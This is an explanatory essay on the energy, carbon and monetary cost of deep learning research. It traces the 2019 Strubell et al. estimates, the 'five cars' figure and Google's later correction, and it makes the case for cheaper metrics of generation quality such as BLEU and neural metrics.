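# The energy and compute cost of deep learning research, and the case for cheap metrics of generation quality

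## How training, running and scoring a model use compute

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds software out of neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Research in this field uses a lot of compute, meaning time on specialised processors, which use a lot of electricity. Researchers began publishing estimates of this use for language models in 2019. Research uses compute both to build models and to measure how good they are. Scoring generated text took very little compute when a simple word count was enough. It took much more once researchers began scoring with neural networks too, and some have since worked on metrics of generation quality (how good a generated translation, summary or image is) that need less compute.

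### Training, inference and the runs before the last one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets the adjustable numbers in that chain, which are called parameters or weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, works backward through the chain to find how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this on new batches for thousands or millions of steps. Inference means running the network with its weights fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with another pass through the network for each, so a long answer takes more compute than a short one.

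Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, calculate GPU-hours by multiplying the length of a run by the number of GPUs, so 8 GPUs working for 10 hours use 80 GPU-hours.

Researchers must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include how much each update changes the weights, the number of layers and the mix of training data. No formula gives the best settings, so researchers train the model several times with different ones, score each version and keep the best. This is called hyperparameter search. Trying every combination of three values for each of three hyperparameters takes 27 runs. Crashed runs, abandoned ideas and ablations (experiments that remove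 one component to see what it contributed) add more. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, counted 4,789 training jobs in the development of a single published model.

López-Rauhut and colleagues had access to the internal logs of Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the lab Kyutai. Training the final versions took under 4% of the compute. Design work and hyperparameter tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%. Moshi was a new kind of system, which probably made the share used for exploration larger. All the work on its fairly standard text component used about 6.5 times as much compute as the final training run, compared with about 40 times for the main model.

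More conventional projects also use most of their compute on development. Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, took 8.34 million GPU-hours, excluding the generation of synthetic training data. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, attribute 82.2% of them to development, so reporting only the final runs would understate the compute about fivefold. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used company finances instead of logs to estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Their error bars are wide, but I know of no accounting of this kind that attributes most of the compute to the final run. Researchers also needed some kind of score for nearly every discarded run to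 know that they should discard it.

### From GPU-hours to energy, carbon and money

Three multiplications turn a run into the quantities people care about:

energy (kWh) = power (kW) × hours × PUE

emissions (kg CO2e) = energy × carbon intensity

electricity cost = energy × price per kWh

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Most of the extra energy goes to cooling. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Strubell and colleagues used 1.58, the world average for 2018, and the Texas data center where Olmo 3 was trained has a PUE of 1.2. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Carbon intensity is the CO2e that the local grid emits per kilowatt-hour, which depends on its mix of coal, gas, nuclear, wind and other sources.

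A hypothetical job keeps 10 GPUs busy for 100 hours. The servers draw 10 kilowatts in total, the PUE is 1.2, the grid emits 0.4 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The job uses 10 kW × 100 h × 1.2 = 1,200 kWh, so it emits 480 kg of CO2e and costs $120 in electricity. On a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, the same job would emit 60 kg, but the electricity bill could stay the same.

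Many researchers rent GPUs by the hour instead of paying for electricity directly, and the rent also covers the chips and the building. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At $2, the 1,000 GPU-hours in the example cost $2,000, many times the price of the electricity. A saving that matters a great deal to a poorly funded lab may therefore reduce carbon emissions only slightly.

Published energy figures differ in which equipment they include. Morrison and colleagues measured the power drawn by the GPUs, multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the processors, memory and other equipment around them, and then multiplied by the PUE. Together, the factors come to about 2.09, so an estimate from GPU power alone would miss more than half of the energy. The energy used per GPU-hour also varies. During one stage of Olmo 3's training, some GPUs generated text while others used it to update the weights.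 For the larger instruction-following model, both groups logged the same number of GPU-hours, but the generating GPUs used 3,575 kWh and the updating GPUs used 768 kWh, because the updating GPUs spent much of their time waiting.

### Scoring text that has many right answers

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is easy to score because each photograph has one correct label, but a sentence can have several good translations. When four translators rendered the same Arabic sentence into English for a 2005 evaluation, they wrote that a prisoner "appeared calm as he was led" to a plane, "appeared calm while being escorted" to it, and "seemed quite calm". A bilingual reader can judge any of these, but human evaluation takes weeks or months and has to be repeated for every new version of a system.

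An automatic metric is a program that gives an output a quality score without a human judge. Most of the older ones compare the output with a reference, an answer that a person has written. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the metric that machine translation research then used for many years. They wanted something cheap enough for developers to check the effect of daily changes. BLEU needs no neural network, only counting:

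1. For each length n from 1 to 4, list every sequence of n consecutive words in the output and count how many also occur in a reference.
2. Cap the count for each sequence at the number of times it occurs in any one reference. Without the cap, an output that repeats "the" seven times would match perfectly against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the match is 2 out of 7.
3. Divide by the number of sequences in the output. This gives four precisions, p1 to p4.
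4. Take their geometric mean, (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4).
5. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty, e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c that of the output. Otherwise a two-word fragment such as "of the" could score perfectly on the sequences it does contain.

Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday". The table gives the matches for two invented outputs, ignoring capital letters. Neither is shorter than the reference, so no brevity penalty applies.

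| Length of word sequence | "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday" | "On Monday the panel turned down the proposal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

The first output reverses the meaning and scores 0.49. The second is a good paraphrase but scores zero, because the geometric mean of the four precisions is zero if any one of them is zero.

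This is somewhat unfair to BLEU, which its inventors designed for whole test sets. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such accidents cancel out over many sentences, because every system is scored against the same references, written by several translators with different styles. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, doubted that this happens reliably. In one of their examples, a translation used "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" for "meddling". It had about as many matches as a garbled translation, yet human judges gave it 4s and 5s out of 5 and the garbled one 2s and 3s. BLEU also constrains word order only loosely. They calculated that one 18-word output could be rearranged in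 at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score.

### Testing a metric against human judgment

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings for a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs and compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. Pearson's r is 1 when the scores plotted against the ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the outputs. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the humans rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Five outputs make ten pairs, so if eight are ranked the same way and two in opposite ways, tau is 0.6.

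Papineni and colleagues first tested BLEU on three commercial translation systems and two human translators, and had two groups of ten judges rate 250 of their translations. BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings from the English speakers and 0.96 with those from the Chinese speakers. But each correlation is based on only five points, one for each system or translator, and the two human translators scored well above the machines on both BLEU and the judges' ratings, which makes a high correlation more likely.

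Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that the correlation between BLEU and human judgments can depend heavily on which systems are compared. Among seven Arabic-to-English entries in the 2005 evaluation, one ranked first with human judges but sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped to choose and edit its translations. The squared correlation between BLEU and human ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved was 0.14 with that entry and 0.87 without it. The other six systems were all of the same type, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. A high correlation among similar systems is therefore weak evidence that BLEU will agree with human judges about a system that works differently.

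How well a metric agrees with human judgments also depends on the language. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) tested four metrics against human judgments. BLEU's agreement with the judges was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate in the other direction. Two neural metrics (automatic metrics that run a neural network), COMET and MetricX, agreed best with the judges in both directions.

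A metric may also do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. System-level tests measure how well it identifies the better of two translation systems overall, and segment-level tests measure how well it identifies the better of two translations of the same passage. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) ran both, using measures based on pairwise comparisons, in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The language model GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, scored higher than BLEU at the system level (0.849 to 0.770) but lower at the segment level (0.489 to 0.543). The test passages that year were unusually long and difficult, and the organisers had no settled explanation for the results.

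### When metrics run, and what an evaluation costs

Researchers never publish most of the scores they compute. During training, they periodically validate the unfinished model by scoring it on held-out examples. Kamal Eddine, Shang and colleagues (2021) note in *FrugalScore* that this can happen once or more per epoch (one pass through the training data), so a slow metric delays the whole experiment. In Moshi's development, excluding its text component, validation took 2.8% of the compute and periodic evaluation on the test set took another 7.2%. Researchers also score every candidate in a hyperparameter search and all the outputs of the rival systems they compare against.

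Metrics also help to make models. Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues (2024), in *xCOMET-lite*, list three such uses:

- filtering, in which a metric scores text from the web and researchers drop the worst of it before training;
- reranking, in which a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score;
- reward, in which reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher.

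Filtering can take a lot of compute. Larionov and colleagues estimate that scoring 10 million translation pairs with a large neural metric would take 142.2 hours on one consumer GPU and use 42.6 kWh, but at their stated power draw of 350 watts it would use about 50 kWh. Neither figure includes PUE.

Using a metric for reranking or as a reward also complicates later comparisons, because the system will tend to score well on that metric and similar ones whether or not readers find its outputs better. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) gave this warning about their automatic rankings, which a human evaluation was to replace.

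The cost of any of these evaluations follows from one identity:

evaluation cost = models or checkpoints × test items × repeats × (generation cost + scoring cost per item)

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Repeats are several attempts at the same item, which researchers use to average out the randomness in a model's answers. A metric that needs less compute lowers only the last term, the compute used for scoring.

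The share of compute that a more efficient metric saves depends on how much compute the model uses to generate the outputs. If an evaluation covers 20 checkpoints, 1,000 items and 3 repeats, the metric has to score 60,000 outputs. Suppose it takes 0.5 GPU-seconds to score each one. If the model takes 0.1 GPU-seconds to generate an output, the evaluation takes 10 GPU-hours, and a metric that uses a tenth of the compute reduces that to 2.5. If the model takes 5.5 GPU-seconds, the evaluation takes 100 GPU-hours, and the more efficient metric reduces that to 92.5. The saving is 7.5 GPU-hours in both cases, which is 75% of the first total and 7.5% of the second.

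A low-compute metric helps most when filtering existing text, because scoring uses all the compute. It can help much less in reinforcement learning on long answers, where generation can use most of the energy. During that stage, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model generated answers averaging over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in its own post-training, the stages after the base model was complete.

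## 2019: the first estimates for language models

Before 2019, computer vision researchers had measured how much power image classifiers draw but had not converted the measurements into carbon or dollars. For language models, Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst knew of no analysis that counted the compute used in development. Writing for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, they estimated the cost of training a published model once, of Google's automated search for a better design, and of developing a model of their own. These estimates vary a lot in quality, and the weakest one became famous.

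### A day of measurement, then multiplication

The estimates covered four models with public code. The Transformer is a neural network design introduced for translation in 2017, and most later language models build on it. Its inventors had trained a base version with 65 million parameters and a big version with 213 million. ELMo and BERT turn words into numerical representations that other programs use for tasks such as parsing. GPT-2 is a text generator from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters.

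Training BERT to completion on a single GPU would have taken months, so Strubell and colleagues trained each model for at most a day. They used one Nvidia Titan X GPU, or three GPUs of another type for ELMo. Software from Nvidia and Intel sampled the power draw throughout, and they averaged the samples. For the length of a full training run they relied on the hours and hardware that each model's developers had reported. They combined the two in one equation:

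p_t = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g × p_g) / 1000

Here p_c is the average power draw of the CPUs in watts, p_r that of the memory and p_g that of one GPU; g is the number of GPUs, t is the training time in hours, and 1.58 is the PUE. Dividing by 1,000 converts watt-hours to kilowatt-hours, so p_t is an amount of energy, although they call it power. They estimated emissions by multiplying p_t by 0.954, the US average in pounds of CO2e per kilowatt-hour.

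The base Transformer, for example, trained for 12 hours on eight P100 GPUs, a setup with an estimated draw of 1,415.78 watts. The energy is 1.58 × 12 × 1,415.78 / 1,000, or about 27 kWh. At 0.954 lb of CO2e per kWh, that comes to 26 lb.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | Energy (kWh) | CO2e (lb) | Cloud price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 8 P100 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 26 | $41–$140 |
| Transformer, big | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–$981 |
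| ELMo | 3 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT, base | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–$12,571 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | no estimate | no estimate | $12,902–$43,008 |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–$3,201,722 |
| Architecture search | 1 TPU v2 chip | about 32,600 | no estimate | no estimate | $44,055–$146,848 |

The lower prices are for capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any moment, and the higher ones are for on-demand rental. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Google had not published their power draw, so the TPU rows have a price but no energy figure.

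For scale, Strubell and colleagues listed emissions of 1,984 lb for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco and 126,000 lb for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. Training BERT once emitted about three quarters as much as the passenger's flight, and training the base Transformer emitted about as much as burning 1.3 gallons of gasoline.

These single-run estimates are rough for two reasons. They combine power readings from a Titan X with hours reported for other GPUs. They also rely on the average US carbon factor, which suits some companies better than others. The 2019 paper used this average because Amazon's cloud, the largest, had a similar energy mix, with 17% from renewables in both cases. The paper's own table put the renewable share at 56% for Google, which had developed the Transformer, BERT and the architecture search. *Energy and Policy Considerations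 for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020) halved the factor because Amazon's renewable share had risen to 50%.

### Where 626,155 pounds came from

Neural architecture search automates design work that researchers otherwise do by hand. A program generates variants of a network, trains and scores each one, and makes new variants from the best. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes such a search at Google for a better Transformer. The search started from the original design and changed some of its components at random.

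Each candidate first trained for 60,000 steps. Once the search was under way, only candidates that scored above the average of the current population trained for another 60,000, and the best of those for 120,000 more. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates stopped after the first 60,000 steps. The whole search took 979 million steps, and would have taken 3.6 billion if every candidate had trained for the full 240,000.

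Strubell and colleagues converted the step count into emissions as follows:

1. The big Transformer had taken 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. That is 0.00028 hours, or about one second, per step.
2. 979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 hours = 274,120 hours. One machine with eight GPUs would need 31 years, and the total is 2.19 million GPU-hours.
3. The machine draws an estimated 1,515.43 watts. With the PUE, 274,120 × 1.51543 × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh.
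4. 656,347 kWh × 0.954 lb = 626,155 lb of CO2e, or 284 metric tons.
5. 626,155 / 126,000 = 4.97, so about five cars over their lifetimes.

The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation begins with a large error. It assumes that each of the 979 million training steps took as long as a step with the full-size model on eight GPUs. So and colleagues searched with base-size models and trained each candidate on a single TPU chip, at 4,096 tokens per step. The eight-GPU machine processed eight times as many tokens per step, with a model more than three times as large.

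The last row of the table avoids this error. For the TPU estimate, Strubell and colleagues used So and colleagues' figure of 10 hours per 300,000 steps for the base model on one chip, which yields about 32,600 hours. The two search rows therefore describe different amounts of work, 2.19 million GPU-hours and 32,600 chip-hours, a ratio of 67. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's chip was only four or five times as fast as a P100, and cuts the emissions estimate 88-fold.

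The mistake was easy to make. So and colleagues kept the full dataset for their search but shrank the model and the batch, and they gave those details in separate parts of the paper. They also wrote that they searched directly on the compute-intensive English-German translation task, because they could find no substitute that needed less compute and predicted the results well enough. A reader could reasonably conclude from this that nothing had been scaled down.

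### 0.1 BLEU for $150,000

Strubell and colleagues described the result of the search as "an increase of just 0.1 BLEU" for at least $150,000 of on-demand compute. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, so the gain is a thousandth of the range. The published version of *The Evolved Transformer* reports 29.8 on the English-German test, against 29.7 for the best earlier system.

The $150,000 is the on-demand price in the TPU row, rounded up from $146,848. The paper therefore based its criticism of the cost on the sounder estimate of the compute, but based its carbon figure on the inflated one. The search would have cost about $44,000 at the lower price for interruptible capacity.

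That may have been a bad bargain, because a gain of 0.1 BLEU may be worth nothing. When So and colleagues trained the same design several times, the scores typically varied by 0.1 or 0.2 from run to run. For the record attempt they trained three copies and submitted the one with the best BLEU on separate validation data. A lead of 0.1 over another group's system is within that variation. BLEU is also a poor way to compare systems that work differently from one another, so even a consistent gain of 0.1 would not show that readers prefer the translations.

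But the record is only one measure of the benefit. Compared with the original Transformer under the same conditions, the new design scored 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU higher at the largest sizes and 0.7 higher at 7 million parameters, a size suitable for phones. It also matched the big Transformer's quality with 37.6% fewer parameters. *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019) announced that Google was releasing the model for anyone to use, so other researchers could benefit from the search without repeating it. Strubell and colleagues' comparison leaves out these gains, which matter most to people with little compute.

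Researchers who want to weigh accuracy against compute therefore need a quality score they can trust. BLEU takes almost no compute, but that saved very little here. A neural metric that took half a GPU-second per sentence would score a test set of 3,000 sentences in 25 minutes, while the search took 32,600 chip-hours. A slower metric that could distinguish a real improvement from noise would have been well worth the extra compute.

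Noise could also mislead the search, since later candidates could be based on one that had scored well by luck. So and colleagues therefore chose among the 15,000 candidates by perplexity rather than BLEU. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns more probability to the words of a reference translation. The team had found it more consistent than BLEU, and it can be computed without generating any translations.

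### The logs of LISA

Strubell and colleagues used their own records to estimate the cost of development. The records came from work by Strubell and McCallum on LISA (Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention), a model that labels parts of speech, analyses the grammar of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. The LISA paper won a best-paper award in 2018 at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. The logs covered all 4,789 training jobs run over the project's 172 days. Many were part of 123 small grid searches, which try every combination of a few settings. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which indicates a crash, and the longest lasted nine days.

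| What they ran | GPU-hours | Cloud price | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 120 | $52–$175 | $5 |
| Tuning for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project (4,789 jobs) | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 | $9,870 |

The project used 2,000 times as much compute as one training run, the equivalent of 58 GPUs running continuously for almost six months. Emissions rose in proportion, from 39 lb for one model to 78,468 lb for the project, about 60% of a car's lifetime emissions. A group that budgeted only for the final model in the published paper would have set aside $175 at most.

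The 239,942 GPU hours were actual running time, which Strubell and colleagues counted from their own logs. The conversions could still have made the totals somewhat too high or too low, since they estimated the power draw, applied the US average carbon factor and used P100 prices for two other types of GPU. They had no logs for the search, so they multiplied a published step count by the time per step from another group's experiment. Any error in that time per step carried through to the energy, the carbon and the GPU price, and only Google had the records to check it.

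The LISA evidence comes from a single project, so it cannot establish what is typical of the field, although MIT Technology Review (2019) described it as likely representative. The ratio of 2,000 would not hold for large models. It was about 40 for Moshi's main model, and nobody could afford to train a model of that size thousands of times. LISA's final run was so small that the researchers could experiment much more freely.

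### Three recommendations

Strubell and colleagues' first recommendation was that authors report how long their models take to train and how sensitive they are to hyperparameters. Other groups often retrain a published model on their own data, and a model that works with its default settings may suit them better than one that scores slightly higher after 24 tuning runs. Readers could also see when researchers had tuned their own model much more than the older ones they compared it with. Such reporting would require a measure of training time that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations, and a standard measure of how much scores vary with the settings.

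They also called for fairer access to compute. Industry had developed most of the models they studied, and they feared that academics would have to drop good ideas they couldn't afford to pursue, while well-funded groups would attract more money. They proposed that governments fund a shared computing center for universities. A server with eight GPUs cost about $20,000 at the time, so the hardware for a project like LISA would have cost $145,000 plus electricity. That is less than half the on-demand cloud price, and later projects could reuse the machines.

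Lastly, "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" urged researchers and companies to put more work into efficient algorithms and hardware. One easy change it suggested was to replace full grid search with random search, which tries a sample of the combinations of settings, or Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next combination. Software for both existed, but NLP researchers rarely used it, probably because it did not work smoothly with the popular deep learning libraries. The 2020 version of the paper gives a rough idea of how little attention efficiency received. Of the 1,149 technical papers at AAAI 2019, a large AI conference, 40 had a word beginning with "efficien" in the title.

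### Five cars in the news

MIT Technology Review covered the paper on June 6, 2019, and opened with the largest figure, reporting that training common large AI models "can emit more than 626,000 pounds" of CO2e, nearly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. Further down, the article explained that the extra emissions came from architecture search, and that BERT, the highest-emitting model without it, had emitted about 1,400 pounds.

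Other outlets repeated the number without the explanation. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet than a car* (2019) gave 284 tonnes as the upper end for "training a single AI". TechRadar applied the car comparison to a single machine learning algorithm. In December 2020 an AI researcher writing in The Conversation gave five cars as an estimate for "training an AI model", without indicating that this was an upper limit.

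Strubell and colleagues shared the blame with the journalists. Their table comparing emissions with cars and flights listed the search under "Training one model (GPU)". One of them then promoted the paper with a tweet showing a table with the five-cars figure, and the tweet spread widely, as Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), including Strubell, recount in *Misinformation by Omission*.

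Later in 2019, CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* pointed out that the search had run in Google's data centers, not on the average US grid. Counting Google's purchases of renewable energy and offsets, it put the search's emissions at about 10 tons. That estimate still used the 656,347 kWh from the original table, so it corrected the carbon factor but not the larger error, which was in the energy figure.

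Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025 and found that 9% still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. Most training runs emit far less, but some emit more. By then, Google had reported 1,248 tons for its Gemma models, and Meta had reported 11,390 tons for Llama 3, about 40 times the five-cars figure.

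## 2020 to 2026: corrections and direct measurements

In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues at Google used records that only the company had to correct the 2019 estimate of its architecture search's energy use and emissions. They reported that the search used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 metric tons of CO2e, compared with the estimated 656 MWh and 284 tons. The corrected emissions are about one-eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions, while the 2019 estimate was equivalent to the lifetime emissions of five cars.

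### Where the factor of 88 comes from

The gap between the two figures is the product of several separate differences:

| | 2019 estimate | Google's records | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in the search | big Transformer | base Transformer | 2.33 |
| Tokens per training step | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Hardware | P100 GPU | TPU v2 | 3.28 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.433 | 0.431 | 1.00 |

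The differences in model and step size multiply to 18.7. They come from mistaking the search's proxy task, a small version of the real problem, for full-size training.

Hardware and PUE account for almost another factor of five, but that difference is not an error in the 2019 paper, which estimated the emissions of such a search on ordinary GPUs in an average US data center. Patterson and colleagues redid that calculation with the proxy task and got 15.2 tons. The 2019 figure was therefore about 19 times too high for that setup, and 88 times too high as an estimate of Google's actual emissions, which is how most readers took it.

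Strubell and colleagues probably underestimated the power draw in their 2019 calculation. They estimated that a P100 and its share of the server drew 189 watts, but Google measured an average of 271 watts across three workloads, including this search. Google's measurement included fans, power supplies and network equipment. Patterson and colleagues suspected that Nvidia's software, which sampled the power once a minute, had missed some of the draw. At 271 watts, the search on ordinary GPUs would have emitted about 22 tons instead of 15, and the 2019 emissions estimate would have been 13 times too high.

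Seven of the nine people who wrote the correction worked at Google, and three of them (So, Liang and Le) had run the search. So Google was in effect auditing itself, using power readings that outsiders couldn't check. But most of the correction doesn't depend on private data. Strubell and colleagues had already worked out about 32,600 TPU hours from published information, and according to Google's logs, 200 chips ran for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip hours. The new information was the power draw of 208 watts per chip, the PUE and the local carbon intensity. Even if the chips had drawn twice the reported power, the search would have emitted only 6.4 tons.

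Strubell and colleagues had only published information to work from in 2019, and Patterson and colleagues agreed that the necessary details were hard to find in it. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) later called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information" in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Strubell had also made suggestions on the 2021 paper. That paper's main recommendation, that developers measure and publish their own energy use and emissions, extends what Strubell and colleagues had asked for in 2019.

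Nobody disputed the count of LISA's training jobs. Patterson and colleagues added only that outsiders cannot verify what a paper reports about its preliminary runs.

### When a search pays for itself

Patterson and colleagues also objected to how people had used the number. Researchers run an architecture search once for a problem area and a family of designs, then reuse the result, but some later papers counted the emissions of the whole search as those of a single training run. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kg of CO2e, roughly 120,000 times less than the 284 tons those papers gave. Patterson and colleagues compared the mistake to adding the footprint of designing an LED bulb on a supercomputer to that of every bulb sold.

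The best evidence in "Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" for reusing an architecture found by search is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Training Meena with the Evolved Transformer used 232 MWh and emitted 96 tons of CO2 equivalent. The paper estimates that the plain Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tons more, about 15 times the emissions of the search that found the Evolved Transformer.

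The 2022 paper concludes from this that searches are a net gain if people train the resulting models "more than a few times". That is true for a model as large as Meena, where one training run is enough, but much less true for the translation model that the search was meant to improve. On Google's chips, the Evolved Transformer needed 30 kWh to match the quality that the plain Transformer reached with 40 kWh. At 10 kWh saved per run, it would take about 750 training runs to recover the 7,500 kWh spent on the search. Energy saved when people use the model would reduce that number, though neither paper measures it.

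The same calculation applies to metrics that need little compute. Building a smaller metric uses compute once, and whether it saves compute overall depends on how many outputs people later score with it.

### Green AI, and what to count

While this argument about one number was going on, four researchers proposed a change in what the field rewards. Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni circulated *Green AI* in 2019 and published it in a computing magazine in December 2020. They used "Red AI" for research that buys better accuracy with more compute, and argued that efficiency should be a criterion for judging papers beside accuracy. They described the cost of a result as proportional to a product:

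cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. For LISA, almost all of the cost came from the hyperparameter experiments.

Like the 2019 team, Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on the hardware, so that a group with an efficient method would not look wasteful just because its GPUs were old. They recommended counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computation requires.

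Patterson and colleagues supported making efficiency a criterion but rejected FLOPs as the measure, because FLOPs may not track time or energy. Fetching a number from a chip's main memory uses about 1,300 picojoules, while one low-precision operation uses 0.21, so a program that does less arithmetic but moves more data can use more energy. One automated search at Google found models that ran faster despite needing 2.4 times as many FLOPs. Across Google, machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of all FLOPs but only 10% to 15% of the energy.

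I think FLOPs are still useful for comparing methods developed on different machines, but they are a poor proxy for energy use. Cutting a metric's operations by 90% may cut its energy use by much less than 90%, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

### How accurate the measuring tools are

Few researchers have a power meter on their servers. Some use an online calculator to estimate emissions from the type of chip, the hours it ran and the region. Patterson and colleagues checked two of these calculators against their own measurements. Estimates from the ML Emissions Calculator ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the measured emissions and were 8% too low on average. Those from Green Algorithms ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times the measured emissions and were 48% too high on average.

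Other tools, such as the widely used CodeCarbon, run alongside the experiment. CodeCarbon reads the power sensors built into the chips where it can and estimates the power use of the rest of the machine. In 2025 Raphael Fischer compared it with external power meters over hundreds of AI experiments. Its estimates followed the overall patterns of consumption well but were off by up to 40%.

An error of 40% in an energy estimate hardly matters when comparing a large neural metric with BLEU, because their energy use differs by orders of magnitude, but it could reverse a finding that a new metric uses 20% less energy than an old one. Two estimates from the same tool on the same machine will share some of their errors, so comparing them is safer than comparing figures from different papers.

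Hardware specifications can also be a poor guide to energy efficiency. Nvidia's V100 GPU is rated for 1.5 times as much computation per watt as Google's TPU v3, but in measurements on large language models, the TPU did twice as much per watt as the V100.

### Final run, failed runs, idle machines, manufacture

Estimates of a model's footprint also differ in what they include. The most careful ones from these years give separate figures for each part.

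| Model | CO2e (tons) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | electricity for the final run, including data center overhead |
| BLOOM (2022) | 24.7 | electricity that the computers used for the final run |
| BLOOM (2022) | 50.5 | the same, plus idle power and manufacture |
| OLMo series (2025) | 493 | final runs, development and manufacture |

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. An international group of volunteers trained it on a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat estimated in 2022 that the final run used 433 MWh, a third of what Patterson and colleagues estimated for GPT-3. Its emissions were 22 times lower, mostly because of France's nuclear power. The French grid emitted 0.057 kg per kWh, against 0.429 for the US average that Patterson and colleagues applied to GPT-3.

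The 24.7 tons cover only the power the computation itself used. Keeping the machines switched on and connected added 14.6 tons, and manufacturing the equipment added 11.2, which brought the total to 50.5 tons, about double. Patterson and colleagues left manufacturing out of both their papers, although they wrote in 2022 that it was probably a bigger climate problem for the computing industry than running AI.

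In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published a similar account for the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, that also covers development. They attributed 312 tons to the final training runs, 159 to development and 22 to manufacturing the hardware, so development added about 50% to the figure for the final runs. For Olmo 3 a year later, Morrison and colleagues found that development took more than four times as much compute as the final runs. A single multiplier for estimating a project's total from its final runs would have been badly wrong for at least one of these projects, even though both came from the same institute.

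Manufacturing the hardware accounted for 22% of BLOOM's total carbon emissions and under 5% of OLMo's. Making a chip emits about the same amount of carbon wherever the chip is used, so manufacturing makes up a larger share of the total when the chip runs on cleaner electricity. The estimates depend on guesses about how long the hardware will last and on limited data from chip makers.

The OLMo researchers also found that power fluctuated between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum, for example falling when the GPUs paused to save a checkpoint. Many estimates multiply the maximum power by the hours of use, which would overstate the energy.

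### Energy per prompt

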